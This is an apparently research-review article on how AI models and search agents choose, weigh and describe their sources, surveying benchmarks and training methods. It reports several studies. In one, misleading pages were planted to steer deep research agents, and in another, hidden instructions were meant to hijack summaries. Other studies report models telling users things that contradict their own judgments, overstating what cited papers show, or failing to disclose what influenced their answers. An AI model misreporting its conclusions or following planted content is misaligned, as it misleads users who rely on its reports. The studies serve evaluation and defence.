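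The example of GPT-5's poor fidelity is also doubtful. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited an archived page of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge called this fabricated, and a search of the page for "99.4%" found nothing. But the page gives estimates of 921,000 deaths and 146.6 million infections, a death rate of about 0.6%, so a reader can calculate the 99.4% figure. The AIS standard accepts such inferences. This one case can't show how many of GPT-5's other failures are similar.

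The type labels have a similar problem. The judge's instructions put corporate blogs under "company", but the judge grouped the fitness app's blog with personal blogs. A medical page fails under either label, but in finance or programming the same mistake would turn a pass into a failure.

The crawler retrieved 58.3% of the pages, which covered 63.2% of the citations. It missed about two-thirds of forum pages, mostly because the sites block automated visitors. Seo and colleagues argue that their suitability failure rates are therefore lower bounds, because the missing pages were more likely to be unsuitable. But PDFs and office documents made up a quarter of the pages it missed, and many of the PDFs were official or research documents that would have scored well, so the true suitability failure rate could be higher or lower than 27.1%.

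The paper's best-known figure, the share of users who meet at least one misleading citation, is up to 96% in the abstract and up to 90% in the introduction. The detailed results support 96%, but as a share of one model's answers, not of users. Of the answers from Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning, 96.1% contained a citation that failed on at least one of the three scores, compared with 71.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which cited fewer sources per answer. Newer models have since replaced most of the ten models tested.

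### A blog that the answer calls commercial

CiteTrace scores whether an answer used a blog, but gives no credit for telling the reader so. When a user asked whether probiotics protect people who swim in dirty water, Perplexity's Sonar introduced one of its points with the words "Commercial sources claim", which accurately described the page it cited, a probiotics company's blog. The citation still scored 1 for suitability, as it would have if Sonar had written "research shows". It also scored 1 for fidelity, because the page didn't contain the claims.

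None of the grid's six source types fits preprints, and the judge's instructions explicitly exclude them from the research paper type. A medical preprint could score 5 if the judge treated its server as an official body, 2 if it treated the server as a company page, or 1 if it treated it as a blog.

### A curated collection against the open web

A public service can avoid unsuitable sources by searching only documents that it has already checked. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. Iceland was preparing for a referendum, set for 29 August 2026, on whether to resume talks on joining the EU. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 expert-written articles and once from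 the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed the answers and flagged unsuitable sources.

Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 (35%) of the 187 web answers they reviewed, and about 10% of the individual citations. Most flags were for untrustworthiness, and the most common complaints were about partisan outlets and opinion pieces. Of the answers from the collection, 6% had a flagged source, but the two rates can't be fairly compared because reviewers could flag the collection's articles only for being out of date.

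The collection's weakness was its limited coverage. Its articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and it produced an answer to the question in 48.5% of reviews, compared with 91.5% for the web. When it fell short, the model's output usually stated that there wasn't enough material. Where both methods produced an answer, accuracy was similar, and reviewers were more willing to publish the answers from the collection with minor edits (87% against 72%).

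The web version already had instructions to avoid blogs and partisan sites and to prefer a list of trusted domains. In a separate test, the list raised the share of citations to those domains from 12% to 21%. A list of domains also doesn't distinguish between pages on the same site. Reviewers flagged several pages on Vísir, a mainstream news site, as untrustworthy, and all of them were opinion pieces sent in by members of the public.

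Small changes in the setup affected which sources the model cited more than the list did. In the main test, the web version never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the test of the list, the same model with the same search tool cited it 50 times with the list and 50 times without. The two tests ran a few days apart, and only the test of the list required citations in a structured format. Einarsson and colleagues can't tell which difference mattered.

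They argue that invented and mismatched citations are becoming rarer as models improve, but that source quality is a problem "that does not recede with scale". Even a model that cites perfectly needs trustworthy sources, and there may be very few on a disputed subject in a small language.

The first half of the argument is right about the direction but easy to overstate. Models can now remove most dead links by checking them, yet fidelity failures in CiteTrace were slightly more common than suitability failures. The second half is plausible but untested, because a single evaluation of one service can't show a trend. *SourceBench* provides some evidence both ways, since GPT-5 chose much better sources than the older GPT-4o (89.1 against 81.5), while Gemini 3 Flash barely improved on Gemini 2.5 Flash (79.0 against 78.3). Seo and colleagues suggest asking current models the same 11,200 questions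 every three months, which would show whether their choice of sources is improving.

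## 2026: what models know about a source and what they say

An AI system that calls a preprint "a published study" may not have recognized it as a preprint. Or it may identify the document correctly when asked, but ignore that fact when answering, or consider it and leave it out of the answer. Each fault needs a different fix. Better data, such as retraction notices in search results, can help with the first, since models seldom recall retractions from memory. It won't help with the other two, because the system already has the information.

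### Which source wins a conflict

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether the type of source affects which of two contradictory facts a model accepts. They used invented people, companies and places so the models couldn't answer from memory. In one example, two tables about a woman named Sarah Kim differ only in her date of birth, and the model has to choose one of the dates. One table comes from the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" and the other from a social media user with a made-up name.

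The measure compares the model's choice with and without the source names:

SP = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

SP stands for source preference, and P(A) is the probability that the model gives answer A. Suppose a model gives A 50% when neither table has a source, and 62% when A comes from the registry and B from the social media user. The source preference is then 12 percentage points in the registry's favor. Schuster and colleagues ran every pair in both orders because many models favor a table based on its position.

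They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Overall, government agencies ranked above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Every model favored a table with a source over one marked "No source available", and most slightly favored people with academic titles. In a separate check, the models identified the type of source 98 to 100% of the time, so failure to recognize the type can't explain the weak preferences some of them showed.

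Showing the social media user's table twice in the prompt overturned the ranking, and all 13 models favored it over the government's. The shift averaged 30 points when the same user supplied both copies and 34 points when two different users did. When a single table had two users' names in its heading, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favored the government's. The models therefore responded mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. A similar weakness could affect web search, where one agency report or press release often appears on many sites.

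An instruction to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then trained a copy of one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to answer prompts with a repeated table as the original model had answered them without the repetition. Training minimized this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × D(original, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original, copy with repetition)

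D measures how far the copy's probabilities are from those the original gave without repetition. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences, and the second penalizes shifts caused by repeating the table.

The training, combined with an instruction to assess the sources' credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, when a government table competed with one that had no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. When the competitor was a social media user, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, but the preference for the government rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points, so the training didn't simply preserve the ranking. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would also have solved this test. Removing repetition is harder on the web, where pages repeat one another in different words.

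They also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source pair, the stated preference was in the same direction as the one in the conflict test, but stronger. In 38, it was reversed. For instance, two models that had favored facts from younger people rated older people as more credible when asked. A developer who only asks a model how it ranks sources could therefore misjudge how it uses them.

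### Recognizing the better record

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, separated recognition from use more directly and included newer models. In their scenarios, two sources disagree about a fact. One has a record of seven correct reports out of eight, and the other has four out of eight, no better than a coin toss. If exactly one of them is right and past accuracy is a fair guide, the odds favor the source with the better record by 7 to 1:

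(7/8 × 4/8) / (1/8 × 4/8) = 7

The researchers asked each model, in separate requests, to name the source with the better record and to choose which source's version to support. They then swapped the two records and left everything else unchanged. The swap effect is 100 points for a model that always follows the better record, since it changes every choice, and zero for a model that ignores the records.

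| Model | Named the better record | Effect of swapping the records (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

All six models could tell which source had the better record, but they ranged from always following that source to ignoring its record completely. GPT-5.4 hardly responded to the records but responded strongly (70.2 points) to another sign of reliability, whether reports came from independent observations or copied the same one.

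The researchers also got two of three models to use the records more without giving them new information. When they restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, the swap effect for Qwen3.5 27B rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points. With a structured list of the same facts and a general rule for weighing evidence, it reached 64.4. The list and rule raised the effect for Qwen3.6 27B from 4.6 to 65.0. The effect for Qwen3.5 9B, a smaller model, never exceeded 0.6, although that model had named the better record 87% of the time in the main test. The researchers tried this on only these three models, all from one company.

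*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found similar differences when a prompt stated how reliable a source was and the source endorsed a wrong answer. Claude and Gemma were more likely to adopt the answer when the stated reliability was 90%. Qwen adopted it at similar rates whether the number was 20%, 50% or 90%.

### Citations attached to single claims

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) presents AuthorityBench, which attaches a citation to a single claim rather than asking a model to choose between rival sources. Its 220,564 prompts pair true and false claims with both real and invented citations, in roughly equal numbers. The claims cover general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and each also appears without a citation for comparison. Seven models responded, and an LLM judge marked whether each response contained a false statement.

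Averaged over true and false claims, adding a citation raised the error rate of every model. The worst combination was a true claim with an invented citation:

| Model | Errors on true claims, no citation | Errors on true claims, invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% |

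The largest increase was 22 points, for Llama 3.1 8B. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models.

Khurana and colleagues describe this as a failure of reasoning under authority pressure, but the errors of three models look more like suspicion of citations than deference to them. Deference should lead a model to accept more cited claims, and so to make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B did the reverse. With an invented citation, Claude's errors rose by 15 points on true claims and fell by 6.5 points on false ones. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds of claim, as if the citation had made them less able to tell true from false.

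Some suspicion would be reasonable, because about half the citations came from a different field than the claim. For general knowledge, even the "real" citations came from papers in the other three fields, since the underlying Wikipedia claims had no academic citations. DeepSeek's error rate on legal claims was 7% with legal citations and 36% with citations from other fields. The judge's verdicts closely matched people's (κ = 0.83), but they were only yes or no, so they can't show whether a response denied a true claim or said something else that was false.

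The prestige of the journal or other venue given for an invented article made almost no difference to models' error rates. Across four levels of prestige, a model's error rates varied by only 0.5 to 3.7 points, with no consistent order.

### When prestige matters

This is consistent with the ranking that Schuster and colleagues found, because models face different tasks in the two tests. When two invented birth dates conflict, the source is the only useful clue. In AuthorityBench, the model can often use what it learned in training, and there is no rival source to prefer. The benchmark also compares stronger and weaker publications, whereas the main ranking compares a government agency with a stranger on social media.

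The way AuthorityBench counts errors could also hide an effect of journal prestige. If a famous journal made a model more willing to accept claims, the model would make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. The published comparison of prestige levels appears to combine the two, so the changes could cancel out. Counting how often models accepted each claim would show whether this happened.

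Prestige has a clearer effect when models choose between papers. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, gave eight models a research question and ten papers and asked for the best one. They then swapped the author names, venues and citation counts between prestigious and obscure papers but kept the titles and abstracts the same. The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because the models ran on default settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt. The drop in recommendations for the most prestigious papers is stronger evidence. They received 52.1% of recommendations with their own details and 32.5% after the swap, close to their 30% share of the list.

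In a pilot with three small models, venue was the strongest of the five signals of prestige, and the authors' institution was the weakest. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar order in four models, where publication in *Nature* rather than a low-prestige journal had 5.7 times the effect of the institution.

Jinadu and colleagues also examined the models' explanations. With a neutral prompt, 31.6% of explanations mentioned some sign of authority. A strong instruction to ignore prestige cut this to 7.6%, but the share of recommendations that changed when the authors and venues did fell only from 44.2% to 31.4%. Prestige could still affect a choice when the explanation didn't mention it, so a reader can't rely on the explanation to learn why the model picked a paper.

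### Misleading pages in research reports

A deep research agent has both problems because it has to choose sources and judge their claims. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues planted misleading pages among the search results for 100 research tasks. The misleading pages for each task all supported the same false conclusion. For a question about simulating catalysts, the planted pages described an imaginary feature of a chemistry program and claimed that 92% of research groups had adopted it. The supposed publisher could be a research center at MIT, a less prominent institute or a forum for enthusiasts of the software.

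The researchers tested two open-source agents, each with three models. Without the planted pages, no report adopted the false conclusion. A report counted as adopting the conclusion only if it endorsed it, not if it merely quoted it.

| Apparent authority of the publisher | Six open-source combinations, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium | 57.7% | 46% |
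| Low | 46.2% | 8% |

The agents responded to authority, but most responded weakly. The open-source agents presented a claim from an enthusiasts' forum as an established finding almost half the time, giving the forum standing it doesn't have. Gemini was far better at rejecting low-authority pages, but it received them as uploaded files rather than search results, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

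The format of the page mattered more than its publisher. When all the pages had high-authority publishers, the open-source agents adopted the false conclusion from 61.0% of pages written like research papers and 37.5% of those written like social media posts. The comparison of publishers by authority used only pages written like papers, so a low-authority page that looked like a forum post might have misled the agents less often.

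The three models that ran the open-source agents could recognize misleading pages when checking them was the whole task, but they adopted conclusions from the same pages during a long research task. They were among five models that had checked each page separately with web search, and the researchers kept only pages that all five judged to be misleading. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because the planted pages were also among the search results the agents could use for confirmation. Adoption also depended on timing, rising from 40.5% when the pages appeared at the start of the research to 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report, with no searches left that could contradict them.

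### The reporting gap

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) compared what models conclude about earlier research with what they tell the user. The main test used 40 research questions from highly rated papers accepted by the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. The papers had appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind excluded them from the models' searches, so each question should have looked unstudied.

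Six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic first answered as they would for a researcher who wanted to check the literature before starting a project. In a new session, the same system received the papers it had found and had to say yes or no: had anyone already studied the question? Two AI models labeled each ordinary answer as "studied", "open" or "hedged". The reporting gap is the difference between the two rates, in percentage points:

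gap = 100 × [P(separate judgment is "no") − P(ordinary answer is "open")]

GPT-6 Astra classified 39 of the 40 questions as unstudied, but only three of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. Its gap is 100 × (39/40 − 3/40) = 90 points.

| System | Judged unstudied | Plainly said so | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
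| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

One question was whether a language model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol's ordinary answer began "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." In the separate judgment, it answered no and gave a 30% probability that an earlier study existed. The paper it had cited covered other privacy settings and used far more of each person's history.

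Astra plainly called 8% of the questions "open". Most of its answers acknowledged that the question was open but said earlier work had answered most of it, which counted as hedging. When Astra received the papers from its own searches as a list of titles and abstracts, its share of plainly "open" answers rose to 30%, which still left a gap of 65 points.

The systems were much clearer about questions that someone had studied. When they had the paper with the answer, they said so plainly in 88 to 100% of ordinary answers.

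### What the cited papers had done

Zyskind also checked the answers' claims about how closely individual papers matched the research question. A paper scored 4 if it answered the question, 3 if it differed in one core part, such as the method or setting, and 2 or lower if it differed in several. The ordinary answers claimed 43 times that a paper scored at least 3, and 34 of these claims were wrong. When the systems checked the papers separately, usually with the full text, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims.

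This comes closest to authority inflation, because the answers describe real papers as settling questions the papers leave open. A researcher told that earlier work has "largely" answered a question may imagine a body of evidence that doesn't exist. Strictly, it is also a failure of support.

The systems didn't just reject everything in the separate checks. In another test, Zyskind changed one or more parts of published questions. Three systems rejected 120 of their 138 wrong claims about the questions with larger changes and kept 230 of their 245 correct claims about those with one change. GPT-6 Astra was the independent grader, so it graded some of its own claims. With Astra's answers excluded, the other systems still rejected 25 of 28 wrong claims about the conference questions.

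Closely related work seems to cause much of the hedging. For 40 of the altered questions, each system received four papers, including the one behind the original question. Replacing that paper with a less relevant one reduced the share of hedged answers from 61% to 33% on average, and from 70% to 18% for Astra. The separate judgments hardly changed. Hedging fell much less for the Claude models, perhaps because they often remembered the missing paper. Among ordinary answers written without that paper, 81% of those that still named it were hedged, compared with 17% of the others.

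### More capable models

Zyskind gave 22 models the same questions and papers and compared the results with each model's score on a public capability index. More capable models made better judgments but had larger reporting gaps. The rank correlation between capability and the gap was +0.81, where +1 would mean identical rankings.

Part of this follows from the formula. A weak model that wrongly judges many open questions as already studied can have only a small gap, or even a negative one. Better judgments raise the first term, so the gap grows even if the ordinary answers stay the same. But the ordinary answers also changed on the conference questions, where the share of plain "open" answers fell as capability rose (−0.75).

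The correlation is weaker among the 16 current models, at +0.59, with a 95% confidence interval from +0.07 to +0.89. Part of the overall correlation therefore reflects the difference between old and new models. The result also does not show that capability itself causes hedging. Stronger models may write longer answers, which have more room for qualifications, or their developers may train them to discuss related work in more detail.

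### Rebuilding the answer

The proposed correction builds the answer from a fixed template instead of asking the model to write a better one. The template starts with the separate judgment, then uses the model's own check of the closest paper to explain what that paper leaves unanswered, and then presents other papers as related work. With the papers from Astra's original searches, this raised the share of plainly "open" answers from 8% to 95%. When all six systems used the same papers, their average rose from 52% to 92%.

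Telling the models to begin with their judgment worked much less well. The opening agreed with the separate judgment 91% of the time, but the share of plainly "open" answers rose only from 52% to 63%, because the models went on to say that earlier work had answered most of the question.

The template can also make answers worse, because it repeats the separate judgment even when that judgment is wrong. With the shared papers, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 wrongly judged 15% and 18% of the open questions as studied. Their ordinary answers to these questions often hedged but never said "studied", so the template replaces some vague answers with confident errors. It can also drop useful sources. In one comparison, Astra kept the paper that answered a question in 73% of cases when it checked abstracts and in all cases when it checked full texts.

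### Is it just caution?

The contrast between clear answers on studied questions and vague ones on open questions is weak evidence of a fault. A good librarian might also hedge on an open question, because no search can prove that nobody has studied it, while one paper can prove that someone has. The yes-or-no judgment also has no middle option, so a model has to choose "no" for a question it could describe as partly studied in an ordinary answer.

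The models' own probability estimates suggest that uncertainty is not the full explanation. In 210 cases, a system put the chance that an earlier study existed at 10% or less. In 127 of these cases (60%), its ordinary answer still suggested that earlier work had answered some or all of the question. The 127 do not include unclear answers. Wrong claims about papers are even harder to excuse as caution, because a careful adviser can warn about related work without exaggerating what it did.

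The separate judgment is also an imperfect record of what a model knows. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) shows that telling a model that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of identical pairs. Zyskind's yes-or-no judgments seem more reliable, since they were 89 to 99% accurate on a mixture of studied and open questions. But when the same systems rated novelty on a five-point scale, their ratings separated studied from open questions barely better than chance.

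Only AI models labeled the ordinary answers. The two labelers agreed on 87% of the answers (κ = 0.80), but on only 78% of those to conference questions with supplied papers. Agreement between models can't show whether a researcher would read "largely studied, but your setting is open" as discouraging or as a fair summary. Most of the questions also concern machine learning, and the study doesn't test whether models that recognize a preprint or a dissent fail to identify it as one in their answers.

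Zyskind asked other AI models, standing in for researchers, whether to pursue each project. When an answer didn't plainly call the question open, the models recommended explaining how the project differed from earlier work 84% of the time, compared with 23% when it did. They recommended dropping a project after only one of 240 answers, so the hedging rarely hid that the question was still open. With the rebuilt answers, the overall rate of recommendations to explain the difference barely changed for one pair of simulated readers, from 52% to 49%, but fell from 70% to 39% for another pair. No human researchers took part, so the effect on real decisions is unknown.

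## From 2022 to 2026: methods for describing sources accurately

Zyskind's template repairs an answer after the model has found and judged its papers. Developers can also intervene earlier, by changing the text a model learns from, how it searches, or how it learns to write answers. Most methods so far aim to make answers accurate or supported by their sources. For instance, GopherCite added exact quotations in 2022, but a quotation looks the same whether it comes from a preprint or a blog.

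### Adding sources to the training text

A model that answers from memory usually can't name its source, because ordinary training doesn't link a fact to the document that contained it. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues tried to create that link in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024). They gave each of 100,000 documents an identifier and trained a small model (1.1 billion parameters) on the documents and identifiers together. They then trained it on questions about half of the documents, with answers that ended with the right identifier, and tested whether it could cite the other half.

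The documents contained facts about invented people, such as where Lora Johnston works. When the identifier appeared only once in a document, the model seldom cited that document correctly. When it appeared after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first citation was right for 47.3% of those. The model therefore gave both the right answer and the right source for about 42% of all questions (0.888 × 0.473).

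The repeated identifiers made the training text about 80% longer and the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. Another version put the identifier only once, at the end, and taught the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. Both versions needed several shuffled copies of each document. The software let the model produce only identifiers that existed, so the test couldn't show how often it would have invented one.

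This method covers only the name of a source, not its standing. A developer could add "preprint" to an identifier, but the label would not be updated after the training run. If a journal retracted the paper a month later, the model would still cite it as sound.

Other researchers add information about documents to make training more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address at its start for most of the training, then left the addresses out in the last stage so that the model could work without them. This sped up training by up to 33%. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference.

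*Beyond URLs* (2025) likewise found that only fine-grained information speeds up training. "Preprint" and "opinion column" are coarse labels that millions of documents share, so they probably wouldn't make training faster, though they might still help a model describe its sources.

Training with metadata also carries a risk. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial languages, found that models trained this way were worse at working out the hidden context of a short prompt. This could affect chatbots, since many of the questions people ask them are short.

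### Ranking and labeling sources in the search

A search system usually ranks pages by how closely their text matches the question, so a clinical guideline and an AI-generated post on the same subject can score about the same. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies the match by a number for the type of source:

new score = similarity × reliability of the source type

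These invented figures for a question about magnesium and sleep show what the formula does:

| Page | Similarity | Reliability | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guideline on sleep problems | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Government page that mentions magnesium once | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Sleep researcher's blog post on this exact question | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| AI-generated post about magnesium | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.27 |

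The guideline rises from third place to first and the AI-generated post drops to last, as intended. But the researcher's post, which matched the question best, now ranks below a page that barely mentions the subject. The paper limits its conclusions to cases where a label already identifies the weak documents. That condition can fail on the open web, where an AI-generated post can be labeled a clinical guide.

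*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) describes a system that estimates each source's reliability instead of assigning it by type. The system generates a separate answer from each source, then takes a vote weighted by reliability. Suppose three blogs, each weighted 0.2, support a claim and a health agency weighted 0.9 contradicts it. An ordinary vote would accept the claim by three to one, but the weighted vote would reject it by 0.9 to 0.6. Generating separate answers takes a lot of computation when there are many sources, and good weights normally require people to check facts.

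Both methods change which sources influence an answer, and neither controls what the answer calls them. For that, the model needs the facts about each document. A search tool could pass them on as labeled fields, as in this invented record:

- Type: preprint
- Posted: 3 May 2026
- Peer review: none recorded
- Retraction: none found on 1 December 2026

Some systems already handle fields of this kind. *Scientific Claim-Source Retrieval Revisited* (2026) covers finding the paper behind a claim, and compares a search over titles and abstracts with one that also has labeled fields for authors and venue. The goal is only to find the source paper, though, and a venue field alone doesn't show whether the journal has since retracted it.

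Fields that label a source are necessary but may not be enough. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) reports that even ChatGPT responded only weakly to credibility labels in its prompt, so the researchers built about 15,000 training examples to teach models to use them. Later models mostly follow a label when the answer depends on it, as in the test on corrections to European Union law, but they can still omit the label from their answers. A developer who adds a "preprint" field should therefore check whether the word appears in the text that readers see.

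### Scoring sources by agreement

A system can also judge sources without knowing anything about their authors. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, score each page by how its claims compare with those of other pages, and keep low-scoring pages out of the summary. By including only well-corroborated pages, they also want to make honest research the best way for website owners to appear in AI summaries.

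The method has four steps:

1. Split the pages at random into two groups.
2. Summarize each group and break the summary into single claims.
3. Record whether each page in the other group supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim, and score the pages.
4. Drop pages below a cutoff and write the final summary from the rest.

Because of the split, no page can influence the claims used to judge it. The score for two pages subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway:

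score = agreement on the same claim − agreement on two different claims

Suppose half the claims are true, and two independent pages are each right 90% of the time. They agree on the same claim when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). On two different claims they agree half the time. Their score is the difference, 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. A page that contradicts every claim agrees with an accurate page half the time, whether the claims are the same or different, so it scores zero.

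Jiang and colleagues tested the method with seven documents per question, written by a language model. Five had the right answer, one was deceptive, and one contained hidden instructions meant to hijack the summary. The table shows how often the summary gave the right answer on two sets of questions:

| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Instruction to include only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
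| Removal of claims without majority support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Agreement scores | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The gain is large, but the test favored the method. Four of the accurate documents were paraphrases of the same reference answer, so they agreed more closely than independent web pages would. The summaries also came from a small, cheap model, and a stronger one might have resisted the hidden instructions without the method. Scoring cost about 7 cents per question.

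The method can fail when pages share errors, because its guarantees depend on errors being independent, and pages that copy one another repeat the same mistakes. Two copies of the same press release always agree on any given claim. If they support half of all claims, their score is 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50, which is higher than the 0.32 for two independent pages that are each right 90% of the time.

Suppose four such copies, no more accurate than guessing, appear alongside three good independent pages. Each copy scores 0.50 with the other three copies and zero with the good pages, for an average of 0.25. Each good page scores 0.32 with the other two and zero with the copies, for an average of 0.11. The cutoff in the experiments was 0.06, so all seven pages would pass and the copies would score highest.

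Jiang and colleagues recommend removing near-duplicates first. That catches copied text but not an error that many authors repeat in their own words, as happened with β amyloid in muscle disease. The training that made a small model less sensitive to repeated tables has the same limitation. Jiang and colleagues also concede that if ten pages say one thing and an equally plausible page says the opposite, agreement gives no reason to believe the single page. They suggest also weighting sources by reputation, which would bring back the problem of the researcher's blog.

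The score measures how far other sources agree with a source, which is part of its standing. But the score only determines which pages the summary uses, so a blog that passes the cutoff can still appear in the summary as "research".

### Training answers to express confidence

When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) applied this standard to whole paragraphs. A model meets the standard if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

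Training has two stages. In the first, the model writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model merges them into one that states how confident to be in each claim. If 90% of the drafts identify a band as Alt-J and 5% identify it as Blur, the merged paragraph expresses high confidence in Alt-J and mentions Blur as a possibility. The original model then trains on these merged paragraphs.

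In the second stage, a separate "reader" model reads a new paragraph and assigns probabilities to possible answers to a question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives the right one:

reward = ln(probability of the right answer)

A paragraph that leads the reader to put 90% probability on the right answer receives a reward of −0.11, while one that leads the reader to put 10% on it receives −2.30. The reward therefore penalizes confident errors far more than honest doubt. The full reward also penalizes inconsistent probabilities and departures from the model's first-stage behavior.

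Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. It was much better calibrated than the same model trained only to be correct, and at least as accurate. This held with human readers for trivia and with simulated readers for science and biomedical questions. The model also improved on biographies, which weren't in its training, though some of the accuracy there came from vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

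This training targets the truth of a claim, but a source with low standing can still make true claims. A blog, for example, may be 95% likely to be right about the boiling point of water.

### Naming what an answer relied on

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, train models to disclose whether outside information changed their answer. This addresses the problem of citations added after the fact. They call the method CREDIT:

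1. The model answers a question that comes with a piece of information, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. It ends with a line that names what it relied on, or "none".
2. The researchers remove the information and ask the question four more times. If the model had given the suggested answer but now gives it at most once, the information was influential. If it still gives that answer three or four times, the information was not. They discard cases with two.
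3. They correct the final line to match this result and leave the rest of the response alone.
4. The model trains on its own corrected responses.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and suggests Sydney. If the model answers "Sydney" but says "Canberra" all four times it is asked without the suggestion, the corrected line names the suggestion. If the user suggests Canberra and the model would have given that answer anyway, the line reads "none", and the model's agreement is independent support for the user's view.

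The main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions that the model credits and the share of other suggestions that it correctly leaves out. Guessing gives a score of 0.50.

| Model | Before training | After training | Influential suggestions missed after training | Others wrongly credited after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |
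| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 6% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 19% | 12% |

Eleven leading models that received only the instruction scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on a larger set of questions. GPT-5.5, for example, credited 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of the others. All four models trained with CREDIT scored higher on that set, although they are much smaller.

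Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, which users don't see. The model scored 0.74 in its reasoning but 0.50 in its final answer. Zyskind's systems had a similar gap between their conclusions in a separate check and their answers to users. Training on the final answer seems necessary for users to benefit.

The range of information covered in training also matters. A model trained only on user suggestions became worse at crediting the output of search and other tools, with balanced accuracy falling from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of information improved performance on all four and partly transferred to others. The score rose from 0.68 to 0.79 for questions in which someone claimed expertise, but it hardly changed for notes in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model. By analogy, a model that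 learns to identify preprints may not learn to identify dissents unless its training includes them.

CREDIT reveals influence but doesn't reduce it, so the trained models were still about as likely to adopt a wrong suggestion. The tests mostly used questions with one short answer, and nobody has tested whether users act on the final line. The method also has no category for a source's standing, so "I relied on the search result" could refer to either a journal article or a forum post.

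### A scored source label

Parts of these two methods could train a model to describe a source's type. The following is an illustration and doesn't come from a published system. Suppose a reader, human or simulated, sees an answer and estimates the chance that the cited document is peer-reviewed, a preprint or a blog post. The Brier score compares the estimate with the truth:

Brier score = sum of (probability − outcome)² over all types

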